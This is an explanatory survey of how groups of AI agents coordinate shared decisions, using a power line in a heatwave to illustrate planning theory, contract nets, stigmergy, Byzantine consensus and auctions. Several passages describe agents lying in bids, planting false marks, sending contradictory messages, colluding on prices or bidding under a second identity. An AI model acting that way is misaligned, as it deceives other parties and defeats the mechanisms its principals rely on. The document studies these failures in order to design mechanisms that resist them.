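# Coordinating decisions among many stakeholders with groups of AI agents

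## The problem, the parties and the terms

Multi-agent coordination is the study of how several AI agents, each making its own choices, can act in ways that fit together. The field took shape in the 1990s around programs with hand-written rules and goals, and much of its theory comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes how large language models have since enabled agents to work from plain-language instructions, make plans that nobody scripted and talk to one another in ordinary English.

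AI agents can help several parties make a decision together, such as customers who share a power network, rescue services that share roads and ambulances, or programmers who change the same code. If each party has its own agent, the agents have to settle who gets what or who does what, often while circumstances are changing. Sometimes the parties all want the same result. More often they want different things, and methods that work well for agents with a shared goal can then fail.

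### Agents and the people behind them

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, then chooses and takes an action towards a goal. Chess engines and self-driving cars fit that description. In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides such an agent into three parts. The model plans. Software called the harness turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. The scaffold supplies tools and memory. An agent that runs the cooling in a warehouse might plan to check the temperature, query a sensor, read the answer and then plan again.

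Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the same loop as three equations:

*a(t) = π(h(t))*, *o(t) = E(a(t))*, *h(t+1) = h(t) + (a(t), o(t))*

Here *h* is the agent's history, the list of what it has done and seen so far. The decision function *π*, which the language model supplies, picks the next action *a* from that history. The environment *E* returns an observation *o*, and the system adds *a* and *o* to the end of the history. When the history is longer than the model can read at once, the system shortens it, so an agent may lose facts in a long negotiation.

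Older textbooks define an agent as more than a loop. It should run without constant human direction, respond promptly to changes, take the initiative, and deal with other agents. Bădică and colleagues report a dispute over whether language-model agents meet this standard. Critics point out that developers mostly tune the models to answer one user's requests, which prepares the models poorly for working out what another agent believes or intends.

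Two or more agents form a multi-agent system once the behaviour of one can depend on another. The link may be a message, a call from one program to another, or just a file that both can edit. Two copies of the same model count as two agents if each runs with its own history.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the decision, and many stakeholders have no agent. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons: there may be no suitable agent on the market, the law may forbid using one, or the infrastructure to run one may be missing. Cost, language or a lack of digital skills can also keep people from using the agents that exist, and some people choose not to use them. Even among parties with agents, one may run a faster or more capable agent than another, or many more agents.

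People can easily overestimate how often agents share a goal. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, count agents as sharing a goal only if they rank every outcome the same way. Members of a team that wins or loses together meet this test, but two agents that want a prize only one can win do not, however alike they look. In practice, agents are most likely to meet it when a single principal runs several of them on one task. Hammond and colleagues note that much of the research on cooperation in AI covers only this case.

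### A power line in a heatwave

Psychologists have studied complex decisions since the 1970s by putting people in charge of simulated companies and towns. *Complex Problem Solving* (Dörner and Funke, 2017) lists five features that make a problem complex: many variables, links between them, change over time, hidden information, and conflicting goals. For a group of agents the links matter most, because each agent's choice alters what the others ought to do. A decision is dynamic if needs or limits change while the parties are still making it. Dörner and Funke cite an early definition of dynamic decisions in which the environment may change because of the decisions, independently of them, or both.

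A small invented example has most of these features. Four parties share a power line during a heatwave: a hospital, a cold store full of food, a depot that charges electric buses, and a housing block. Each wants one block of power, but the line can supply only three. An hour later, the heat has reduced the line's capacity to two blocks, and the depot's need has become more urgent.

| | First hour | Second hour |
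|---|---|---|
| Value to the hospital | 90 | 90 |
| Value to the cold store | 60 | 60 |
| Value to the bus depot | 40 | 70 |
| Value to the housing block | 30 | 30 |
| Blocks available | 3 | 2 |
| Highest total value | 190 (hospital, cold store, depot) | 160 (hospital, depot) |

Whether the depot should start charging depends on what the other three do, since a fourth block overloads the line. The cold store loses its power in the second hour although nothing about it has changed. A planner who kept the first hour's ranking and dropped the lowest-ranked party served would give the two blocks to the hospital and the cold store, for a total of 150 instead of 160. The depot's new value is hidden information until the depot reports it.

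The table also assumes that spoiled food, late buses and hot bedrooms can be put on one scale and added up, which real parties would dispute. Under that rule the housing block gets nothing in either hour, whereas a rule of taking turns would eventually serve it. Its tenants may also have no say in the number 30. If the landlord runs the agent, the landlord is the principal and the tenants are stakeholders with no agent of their own.

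The power line example, with four parties and two hours, is a very small problem. One of the simulated towns, Lohhausen, had more than 2,000 variables, and Dörner and Funke warn that tiny test problems can lose what makes the large ones hard. The example is useful for following messages and doing sums, but it gives little evidence of how agents would cope with a real grid.

### Who sends what to whom

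Coordination means choosing actions that fit together when the result depends on what several agents do. Kim and colleagues distinguish it from communication, which means only passing messages. They compare four arrangements of agents, which differ in who may message whom.

In the independent arrangement, the four agents don't communicate with one another. Each sends its answer to an aggregator, a component that collects the answers and combines them without comparing them. The hospital's agent and the other three each ask for a block, so the aggregator produces a plan for four blocks on a line that carries three. In the second hour, the same plan exceeds the line's capacity by two blocks. A component that applied a rule, such as serving the highest bids first, would be running a mechanism rather than just aggregating. A mechanism is a rule, such as an auction or a vote, that turns what the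 parties report into a decision.

The centralised arrangement adds an orchestrator, an agent that splits up a task, assigns the parts and checks the results. It asks each of the four agents what a block is worth, and each replies to the orchestrator alone. Using the first hour's figures, it picks the hospital, the cold store and the depot, and tells all four agents. If it later learns that the line has shrunk but keeps using the depot's old value of 40 instead of asking again, it cuts off the wrong party. Somebody also has to own the orchestrator. If the four organisations do not trust any one of them to own it, they may prefer federated governance, in which each runs its own agents in a shared environment under agreed rules.

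The decentralised arrangement has no orchestrator, and every agent writes to every other. The hospital's agent sends its value to the cold store, the depot and the housing block, and receives theirs. After one round all four hold the same four numbers and can work out the same plan. Further rounds let them object, revise and confirm. They have reached consensus when all properly working agents hold the same decision. This definition excludes Byzantine agents, which may behave arbitrarily through a fault or malice, for instance by telling the hospital one value and the cold store another.

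The hybrid arrangement keeps the orchestrator and adds a few direct links between agents, for example between those of the cold store and the depot. When the depot's value rises to 70, its agent writes directly to the cold store's agent and the two work out a swap. They report it to the orchestrator, which checks it against the new limit and confirms it to everyone.

| Arrangement | Messages in one round of the example | Overhead compared with a single agent, as measured by Kim and colleagues |
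|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 58% |
| Centralised | 8 (four questions, four replies) | 285% |
| Decentralised | 12 | 263% |
| Hybrid, one direct link | 10 | 515% |

The overhead figures come from tests on tasks such as financial research and software repair, where all the agents worked towards one result. Overhead depends on the number of rounds as well as the number of links. With *n* agents taking up to *k* steps each, language model calls grow as *n × k* in the independent arrangement, but as *r × n × k* when an orchestrator runs *r* rounds.

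Besides a map of links, the agents need a coordination protocol, the rule that fixes who communicates what, in which order, and how a decision is made. Every trace above also assumed honest reports. If the agents all served one principal, the housing block's agent could report 30 and step aside, but an agent that answers only to the landlord has a reason to report 100. Auctions and bargaining rules are attempts to deal with this incentive. None of the four arrangements does so by itself.

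### Self-organisation is something else

A decentralised system has no centre. Its roles, order or rules are self-organised only if they arise from the agents' own interaction and nobody outside assigns them. Writers on agents often treat decentralisation and self-organisation as one idea, as Bădică and colleagues do when they describe decentralised control as the case in which agents "self-organize".

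*Self-organization in multi-agent systems* (Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos, 2005) defines self-organisation as a process by which a system changes its own organisation while running, "without explicit external command". It calls the process strong if there is no central control, and weak if a centre inside the system directs the change. *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* (De Wolf and Holvoet, 2005) also allows for a centre, because a group may organise itself by electing a controlling agent and later replacing it.

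So a group can have one property without the other. If the network operator orders the four agents on the power line to write to one another in a fixed sequence for the whole summer, they are decentralised but have not organised themselves. If they start as equals, elect the hospital's agent as orchestrator and switch to the depot's when the hospital's connection fails, they have organised themselves into a centralised group.

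De Wolf and Holvoet add that the answer depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. An operator who appoints the orchestrator is an outside controller if the system consists of only the four agents, but part of the system if it includes the operator. In either case, a self-organising system can receive information from outside, such as "the line is down to two blocks", but not commands, such as "switch off the cold store". Self-organisation usually comes from an algorithm that somebody wrote for the purpose, as PosoMAS's *Concept* page on the term, part of a guide for software engineers, notes.

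Many current systems are mixtures. For example, *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) tests a protocol in which the designer fixes the order in which the agents act, but the agents choose their own roles.

### Three ways to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of agent groups by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and by how far their goals agree.

Miscoordination is a failure to fit actions together despite compatible goals. Hammond and colleagues simulated two driving models, one trained to yield to ambulances on the right and the other on the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. The same thing happens on the power line if the hospital learns of the depot's higher value but the cold store doesn't. The cold store and the depot then both plan to use the line along with the hospital, which makes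 three blocks on a line that can carry only two.

Conflict is harm that agents do to one another because their goals clash. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly to include any outcome among parties with partly different goals that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. Their everyday example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. A block of power left unused while the depot and the housing block dispute it would also count.

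Collusion is cooperation that harms others or breaks the rules the agents are meant to follow. After German petrol stations adopted price-setting algorithms, margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competing stations. Hammond and colleagues see this as a strong sign that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up together.

Better models will not necessarily fix all three problems. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another, but think that conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing a goal that clashes with other people's. Making each agent loyal to its own principal does not help if the principals disagree, since an agent loyal to the depot will still try to get the cold store's block.

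### What the evidence can show

Theory can prove what must happen, but only under its assumptions, such as that every party knows what a block is worth to it. Field trials in power, traffic and trading show what worked on real equipment, but they used older agents that were much narrower than today's. Controlled experiments with language-model agents can isolate a cause by changing one thing at a time. Their weak point is validity, Reid and colleagues' term for how well a test result predicts behaviour in deployment. Trials with people can show whether principals recognise their own wishes in what an agent says for them. Observation of running systems reveals problems that experimenters did not think to test for, but it seldom identifies the cause. There is also not yet much to observe. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents to one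 another outside software development. Official and legal analysis can establish who is answerable and who has the power to step in, but tests are needed to show whether a given safeguard works.

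## Theory: agents that share a goal

Agents that have exactly the same goal can still choose conflicting actions, because each sees only part of the situation and has to act before it knows what the others saw or chose. Researchers study this problem with a model called the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman defined the model and worked out how hard it is to solve.

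### Planning on partial information

A Dec-POMDP consists of:

- a set of agents, each with its own list of possible actions;
- a set of states, which are complete descriptions of the situation, and the probability of starting in each;
- transition probabilities *P(s′ | s, a)*, the chance that state *s* turns into *s′* when the agents take the joint action *a*;
- a list of observations for each agent, and the chance of each observation given the agents' actions and the state that follows;
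- one reward *R(s, a)*, which all the agents share;
- a horizon *h*, the number of steps.

The aim is to find the set of plans, one per agent, with the highest expected total reward over the *h* steps. In *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*, Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2014) give the example of robots that clear rubbish from an office. One robot can carry a small bin, but a large bin takes at least two. Each robot knows its own battery level but not its partner's, and sees only the bins nearby. A robot beside a full large bin must decide whether to wait for a partner that may be out of sight and nearly out of power.

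A plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations an agent might receive, so the number of plans grows very fast with the number of steps. Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations. Over three steps, an agent faces one situation at the start, two after its first observation and four after its second. Choosing between two actions in each of these seven situations gives 2⁷ = 128 plans. Any plan of one agent can go with any plan of the other, so there are 128 × 128 = 16,384 joint plans. A fourth step adds eight situations per agent and raises the total to 2³⁰, or about a billion. A fifth raises it to 2⁶², more than four billion billion. In general, an agent with *|A|* actions and *|O|* observations has *|A|* to the power *(|O|ʰ − 1)/(|O| − 1)* plans over *h* steps.

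Bernstein and colleagues proved that solving a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, meaning that the number of steps can multiply each time the problem grows a little. A NEXP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NEXP. Some of those problems can't be solved in polynomial time, so no fast algorithm can solve all Dec-POMDPs. Bernstein and colleagues expect any exact method to need doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas the known exact methods for a single agent with partial information need only exponential time.

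Their proof uses the puzzle of deciding whether tiles of given types can cover a huge grid under rules about which types may be neighbours. In the two-agent version, each agent sees one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it without seeing the other's square. They avoid a penalty only if both tiles could belong to the same correct tiling. To avoid it for every possible pair of squares, they must agree on a complete tiling beforehand. The agents share the same goal, so the difficulty comes entirely from acting on separate information.

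If agents could share every observation instantly and without limit, they could plan as a single agent. Real channels are limited and sometimes fail, so agents also have to decide which messages are worth sending. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problem they studied. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that finding a plan guaranteed to be within a fixed distance of the best is also NEXP-complete. Approximate methods can handle hundreds of agents but don't provide this guarantee.

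These are worst-case results, and many practical problems are easier. Goldman and Zilberstein identified some classes of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Problems can also be easier when agents are interchangeable. If eight of twelve identical agents take one action and four take another, there are 495 ways to assign the actions, all with the same outcome. In *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, Karabulut and Braun (2026) therefore count how many agents follow each plan rather than tracking which ones do. The computation then grows only polynomially with the number of agents if they fall into a few groups of interchangeable members. The number of plans still explodes as the horizon gets longer.

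A Dec-POMDP has one shared reward, so it cannot describe the four parties competing for the power line. Giving each agent its own reward turns the model into a partially observable stochastic game, in which the joint plan that is best for one party may be bad for another.

### Four identical agents, four jobs

Suppose the network operator runs four identical repair agents, and four substations need inspecting. The agents can't communicate, so each picks a substation at random. Of the 4⁴ = 256 possible combinations of choices, 4! = 24 cover all four substations, so the agents succeed with probability 24/256, or 9.4%. On average, 1.3 substations get no visit.

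Identical agents can't do better than this in a single attempt. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, proved that if *N* agents choose among *K* jobs with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose differently is at most

*(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)*

The agents reach this maximum when each is equally likely to choose any job. A shared preference, such as for the nearest substation, makes collisions more common, and agents that always reach the same answer collide every time. The risk also grows with repeated choices. If two agents have to clear eight targets, one each per step, their chance of avoiding a collision is at most 7/8 at the first step and at most about 27% over all four steps.

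Choosing at random works badly when a job needs every agent in the same place. Four agents choosing at random among four substations all go to the same one with probability 4/256, or 1.6%, whereas agents that reason identically always do. Identical reasoning fails when the agents need to spread out. Yuan and colleagues call this double problem the symmetry trap, and their tests show that language-model agents fall into it too.

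Symmetry breaking means giving identical agents some reason to act differently. If the operator numbers the agents from 1 to 4 and each takes the substation with its own number, they succeed every time without sending a message. This works only if all the agents know and follow the rule. An operator that owns all four agents can impose the rule, but four rival repair firms might all want the number that goes with the best-paid job.

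### The contract net

A fixed numbering is less useful when jobs arrive unpredictably or agents have different abilities. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a way for agents to divide up jobs as they arise:

1. **Announce.** The agent with a job, called the manager, broadcasts a short description, the conditions that bidders must meet, the information it wants in a bid, and a deadline.
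2. **Bid.** Idle agents that meet the conditions rank the announcements they have received. Each bids on the job it likes best and describes its relevant abilities.
3. **Award.** The manager ranks the bids and gives the job to the best bidder, which becomes the contractor. It can do so before the deadline if it receives a good enough bid. The contractor does the job and reports the result.

Smith tested the protocol on a simulated network of sensors that tracked vehicles. In one exchange, a processor with no sensors announced the job of collecting signals in its area. A sensor node replied with its position and a list of three sensors, and the processor awarded it the job and told it to use two of them. Managers chose nodes to get different types of sensors spread over the area, while sensor nodes chose the nearest manager. An agent can also be a manager for one job and a contractor for another,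 or split up a job it has won and announce the parts. If a contractor breaks down, the manager announces the job again.

Smith assumed that messages arrive reliably, that all the agents understand a common language and that their clocks are synchronized. Synchronization matters least, since a late bid leads at worst to a poorer choice of contractor. Sudden change is a bigger problem, because contractors worked through their awards in order of arrival and an urgent job could wait behind a trivial one.

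The assumption that agents bid honestly is the first to fail when they have different principals. Sandholm (1993) observed that Smith's agents were "totally cooperative" and had no formal rule for deciding what to bid. Sandholm added prices so that competing freight companies could trade deliveries. Suppose a delivery adds 100 to one company's costs but only 40 to those of a rival whose lorry already passes the address. The first company announces the delivery with a maximum price of 100. The rival bids 40 and wins, and the total cost falls by 60. Sandholm's programs bid their estimated cost, but the protocol doesn't force companies to do so. A rival that sees the maximum price and expects no competition could bid 99. Language-model agents can have the same problem. In the version of the contract net in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each bid includes the agent's own estimate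 of its confidence and of the time it needs, so an agent competing for the job has a reason to overstate its confidence and understate the time.

Prices also make it more expensive to change plans, because a company may have promised a lorry that it later needs elsewhere. In *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, Sandholm and Lesser let either side withdraw by paying the other a penalty. They showed that this can make some deals worthwhile that neither side could accept if they were fully binding, even if the agents use the right to withdraw manipulatively.

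### Marks left in the environment

Agents can also coordinate without addressing one another, through marks they leave in their shared surroundings. This is called stigmergy. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) traces the idea to Grassé, who used it in 1959 to explain how termites build nests. A termite drops material carrying a pheromone, a scent that attracts other termites. They add more material in the same place, and a structure grows although no termite has a plan for it.

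Dorigo, Maniezzo and Colorni (1996), in *The Ant System*, applied a similar idea to computer search, using simulated ants that lay trails along the routes they try. In the usual notation, the trail on each stretch of a route changes after every round as follows:

*τ ← (1 − ρ)τ + Σ Q/L*

Here *τ* is the strength of the trail and *ρ* is the fraction that evaporates in a round. The sum runs over the ants that used the stretch in that round. *L* is the length of an ant's whole route and *Q* is a constant, so ants on short routes leave stronger marks.

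For example, suppose a 2 km road and a 4 km road both lead to a substation. In every round, one scout travels each road and leaves a mark. Other agents then choose between the roads in proportion to the strength of the trails. Both trails start at 10, with *ρ* = 0.5 and *Q* = 20. After one round, the short road's trail is 5 + 10 = 15 and the long road's is 5 + 5 = 10, so an agent takes the short road 60% of the time. After ten rounds, the trails are about 20 and 10.

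Now a flood closes the short road, and its scout stops leaving marks. The trail there halves to 10 in the next round and 5 in the round after, while the long road's trail stays at 10, so most agents soon switch to the long road. Without evaporation, the short road's trail would have reached 110 before the flood and the long road's 60, and the long road would need ten more rounds to match it.

The evaporation rate therefore has to suit the pace of change. Agents follow old information if marks fade too slowly and lose information that is still good if they fade too fast. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) describes the problem on blockchains, where a record stays unchanged until somebody pays to change it. An expired job still marked "open" can keep attracting agents indefinitely. The paper's suggested remedies include an expiry date and a reward that shrinks over time.

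To coordinate through stigmergy, agents only need to read and write in the same place. They don't have to message each other directly or be active at the same time. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents can start coordinating through a shared store without being told to.

The method relies on accurate marks, and this assumption fails first when the agents have different principals. Marks can become inaccurate without anybody lying, since an agent has little reason to remove an out-of-date mark if only other people's agents benefit. Lying is also easy, because the update rule has no term for who left a mark or whether it is true. The bus depot's agent, for example, could mark the short road as closed to keep it clear for its buses.

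### Agreement despite liars

Byzantine consensus is consensus that holds even if some of the agents lie or break down (these are called Byzantine agents). If all the honest agents start with the same value, they must also keep it. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) sets out the classical limits. When every agent can message every other, exact agreement among *N* agents with up to *B* Byzantine ones is possible only if *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1, and it takes at least *B* + 1 rounds of messages.

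Three agents can't be guaranteed to reach agreement if one of them lies. Suppose the hospital, the cold store and the depot must agree whether the power line can carry two blocks or three. The hospital's sensor reads 3 and the depot's reads 2. The cold store's agent lies, telling the hospital "3" and the depot "2". When the hospital and the depot tell each other what they heard from the cold store, their reports conflict, but the cold store denies to each that it told the other something different. The hospital cannot rule out that the depot is the liar. In that case both honest agents would have started with 3 and would have to settle on it, so the hospital has to choose 3. By the same reasoning, the depot has to choose 2, and the two honest agents disagree. More rounds of messages don't help, because the cold store can keep telling both stories.

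The argument extends to any group in which a third of the agents may lie, such as six agents with two liars, because each third of the group can play the role of one agent in the example. Two of the three agents in the example were honest, so securing an honest majority, which is how Anand and Pappas explain the limit, can't be the full reason for it.

Adding the housing block makes agreement possible. Its sensor reads 2, and the cold store's agent tells it "2" as well.

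1. **First round.** Each agent sends its number to the other three. The hospital now holds two 3s and two 2s, while the depot holds one 3 and three 2s, so they might still decide differently.
2. **Second round.** Each agent passes on what it heard. All three honest agents learn that the cold store's agent said "3" once and "2" twice, and they record its number as 2. The cold store's agent could misreport the hospital's number to the depot, but the depot also has the hospital's own message and an honest report from the housing block.

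The honest agents now hold the same four numbers, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and choose the majority value, 2.

The second round is necessary because a liar can send conflicting messages in the last round, when the other agents have no round left to compare them. Roughly, each extra round of hiding a contradiction requires another liar, so *B* liars can hide one for at most *B* rounds. Tolerating two liars requires seven agents and three rounds.

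If not all agents are directly linked, every pair must also have at least 2*B* + 1 separate routes between them, so that liars cannot control most of the routes. In the centralised arrangement, all messages pass through the orchestrator, so a dishonest orchestrator can prevent agreement.

The classical results also assume that messages arrive on time and that each agent knows who sent them. The quantity the agents are trying to agree on has to stay the same from round to round. If the line loses capacity between the first round and the second, the agents will agree on the old capacity. Even when all the conditions hold, agents need a suitable algorithm, and Anand and Pappas found that language-model agents without one often failed to agree.

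When agents have different principals, the first assumption to fail is the limit on the number of liars. The limit is reasonable for equipment that breaks down occasionally and independently, but a power shortage gives several parties a reason to cheat at the same time, and two cheats among four agents exceed it. Consensus also protects only against agents that disrupt the agreement. If the housing block's agent exaggerates its need but tells everyone the same number, the messages match and the group agrees on the false number.

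## Theory: parties that want different things

An agent that serves one party has little reason to consider how its choices harm the others, and it may gain by lying about what its own party needs. Economists have studied both problems for decades, mostly among people and firms. Their results apply to software agents as long as each agent consistently pursues its party's interests.

### The price of anarchy

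Suppose many drivers travel from the same suburb to the same town, and each can take either of two roads. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers who use it.

As long as anybody is on the long road, the short one is faster, so drivers keep switching until all of them are on the short road and the trip takes an hour. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. A planner would instead minimise the average journey time:

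*x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1*

The slope of this curve, 2*x* − 1, is zero at *x* = 1/2. Half the drivers then need half an hour and the rest need an hour, for an average of 3/4 of an hour, and nobody is worse off than before. The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, which here is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) traces the example to the economist Pigou in 1920.

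Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that the worst possible price of anarchy is 4/3 for a network of any size if the delay on each road rises linearly with traffic. It can be higher if roads clog up suddenly. If the short road takes *x*¹⁰ hours, selfish drivers still need an hour, but a planner who sent 21% of them the long way could cut the average to 0.28 hours. The price of anarchy is then about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the exponent rises.

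Adding a road can even make every driver's trip longer, a result known as Braess's paradox. In one example, two routes lead into town. Each has a road that always takes an hour and a road that takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers using it, but the two routes have these roads in opposite orders. Half the drivers choose each route, and everyone needs an hour and a half. If an instant link is then added between the midpoints, drivers can use both *x* roads and skip the one-hour roads. All of them do, and everyone needs two hours. No driver can save time by switching alone, because every other route also takes two hours.

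One remedy is to charge drivers for the delay they cause to others. On the short road in Pigou's example, that delay is *x* hours, so a driver's travel time plus the charge, measured in hours, is 2*x*. This equals the long road's one hour when *x* is 1/2, so selfish drivers choose the planner's split. Setting the charge requires knowing how delay depends on traffic. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) considers a cruder remedy, which adds delay to roads and counts the added delay as a loss. It still lowers the worst ratio for two parallel roads with straight-line delays from 4/3 to about 1.19.

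### An auction for the power line

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction uses the same idea as the toll. Each party submits a sealed bid, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total. Each winner then pays the amount by which its presence lowers the total for the others. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* explains that when the units are identical, a bidder who wins one unit pays the highest losing bid made by anybody else.

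In the first hour of the power line example, there are three blocks of power. The hospital bids 90, the cold store 60, the bus depot 40 and the housing block 30. Without the hospital, the other three would each get a block, worth 60 + 40 + 30 = 130 in total. With it, they get 60 + 40 = 100, so the hospital pays the difference of 30. The cold store and the depot also pay 30 each. In the second hour there are only two blocks, and the depot bids 70. The hospital and the depot win, and each pays the 60 that the cold store would have gained in its place.

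| | First hour: bid | Pays | Gain | Second hour: bid | Pays | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 90 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Cold store | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 | no block | 0 |
| Bus depot | 40 | 30 | 10 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Housing block | 30 | no block | 0 | 30 | no block | 0 |

Suppose the landlord's agent bids 100 in the first hour instead of 30. It wins a block that would have gone to the depot, but it pays 40, the depot's bid, for a block worth 30 to the landlord. The depot can't gain by bidding low either. It pays 30 for its block whatever it bids above 30, and if it bids below 30, it loses a block worth 40 to it.

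The general argument is short. Let *V* be what a bidder's share is truly worth to it, *O* the total of the others' bids for what they get, and *C* the highest total the others could have reached without this bidder. The bidder pays *C* − *O*, so its gain is

*V − (C − O) = V + O − C*

The bidder cannot change *C*, so it wants *V* + *O* to be as large as possible. If it bids honestly, the auctioneer maximises this same sum. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the other bidders do.

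The argument covers only a bidder acting alone. The housing block's losing bid sets the price in the first hour, so the other three could pay it to stay away and get their blocks for nothing. Ausubel and Milgrom describe another trick in a sale of two radio licences. One bidder offers $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence. Two others each value one licence at $0.5 billion, so they would lose if they bid what it is worth to them. But if both bid $2 billion, each wins a licence and pays nothing, because the other bidders' winning bids would total $2 billion whether or not it took part. A single bidder could do this under two names, and running a second agent is an easy way to get a second name. The trick fails if all the bidders treat the units as substitutes, as they do when each wants just one block.

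The operator of the power line, which is the seller, collects 120 in the second hour but would collect only 90 if the line could still carry three blocks. An operator that keeps the money therefore has a reason to understate the capacity. Sharing the proceeds equally among the four parties would remove that reason, but the housing block's agent could then gain by raising its bid. If it bid 39 in the first hour instead of 30, it would raise the price for the three winners and increase its own share from 22.50 to 29.25.

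### Bids and the ability to pay

A money bid reflects what a party can afford as well as what it needs. If the heat endangers the tenants' health but they can raise only 30, the auction ranks them last in both hours, even though every agent honestly reports what its party would pay. Limited budgets also weaken the case for honest bidding. Ausubel and Milgrom show this with a bidder who wants two licences but cannot afford to bid their full value. Depending on what a rival does, the bidder may need to bid low on a single licence to win both, or high to be sure of winning one.

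The operator could give every party the same budget of credits that can only buy power, so that a rich party can't outbid a poor one with outside money. But the VCG auction works only if bidders value the credits they don't spend. If the credits expire after an hour, each agent may as well bid its whole budget, and the operator can't learn from the bids how much each party needs power. If the credits last all summer, the bids are more informative because spending credits now leaves fewer for later. However, the agents then have to plan their spending, and honest bidding is no longer a simple rule. Equal budgets may also be unfair to a party that needs power more often than the others.

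A priority rule can protect an essential service directly. If the hospital always gets a block for free and the others bid for what is left, the depot still wins the remaining block in the second hour and pays 60. The only difference is that the hospital pays nothing. Honest bidding is still optimal for the other three, since Ausubel and Milgrom note that the auctioneer can add constraints like this without invalidating the theory. But somebody has to decide who gets priority, and if parties can get it by calling their own need urgent, they again have a reason to lie. The hospital also has no reason to give up its free block on a day when its own generator would be enough.

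Rotation needs no bids, so the parties have nothing to lie about. If the first hour's conditions lasted for four hours and each party sat out once, the total value would be 660, compared with 760 under the auction. Most of that loss comes from the hospital's turn without power. If the hospital always had a block and the other three parties took turns with the remaining two, the loss would be 40 out of 570 over three hours, and the tenants would have power for two hours in three. Rotation's weakness is that it ignores changes in need, so the depot's turn comes no sooner when its buses are urgently needed.

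### Double auctions

The power line has one seller, but in a double auction, sellers compete as well as buyers. Suppose the four parties make their second-hour bids of 90, 70, 60 and 30, and four owners of batteries and generators offer one block each, asking 20, 40, 65 and 80.

The auctioneer sorts the bids from high to low and the asks from low to high, then pairs them off. The bid of 90 is paired with the ask of 20, and 70 with 40. The next buyer offers 60 but the next seller wants 65, so trading stops at two blocks. The auctioneer then sets a single price at which buyers want as many blocks as sellers offer. Any price between 60 and 65 works, such as the midpoint of 62.50. At a price of 55, three buyers would want a block but only two sellers would supply one. Some markets clear in batches like this, while others immediately match each new bid or ask with the best offer available. A field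 trial on the Olympic Peninsula in the US used a double auction for electricity.

Traders can still gain a little by lying. If the seller who asked for 40 asks for 64 instead, the range of possible prices narrows to between 64 and 65, and the seller gets 64.50. Asking for more than 65 would lose the sale. Each trader has less influence on the price as the market grows, and *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites several proofs that the losses vanish when there are very many buyers and sellers. The losses are largest when there is one buyer and one seller.

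### Bargaining between two parties

With only one buyer and one seller, there is no competition to narrow the range of possible prices, and the two have to agree on how to divide the gain from the trade. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) worked out what each should expect to get if both are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences.

Suppose two parties can share 100 units if they agree. If they don't, one ends up with 20 and the other with 10. Nash's solution is the split that maximises the product of their gains over these fallback outcomes:

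*(x − 20) × (y − 10)*, where *x + y = 100*

An agreement creates 100 − 20 − 10 = 70 extra units. If the first party gains *g* of these, the second gains 70 − *g*, and the product of their gains, *g*(70 − *g*), is largest at *g* = 35. The parties therefore get 20 + 35 = 55 and 10 + 35 = 45. The product is then 1,225, compared with 1,200 for an even split of 50 each.

Nash derived the product rule from a few assumptions. The parties never settle for an agreement if another would be better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. If they would choose a deal from a list, they would still choose it after other deals were removed. The units for measuring each party's satisfaction are arbitrary, so doubling all of one party's numbers must not change the deal.

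The gains in the example are equal because both sides value each unit alike. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but each gain is measured on a different scale, so comparing the numbers doesn't show who did better.

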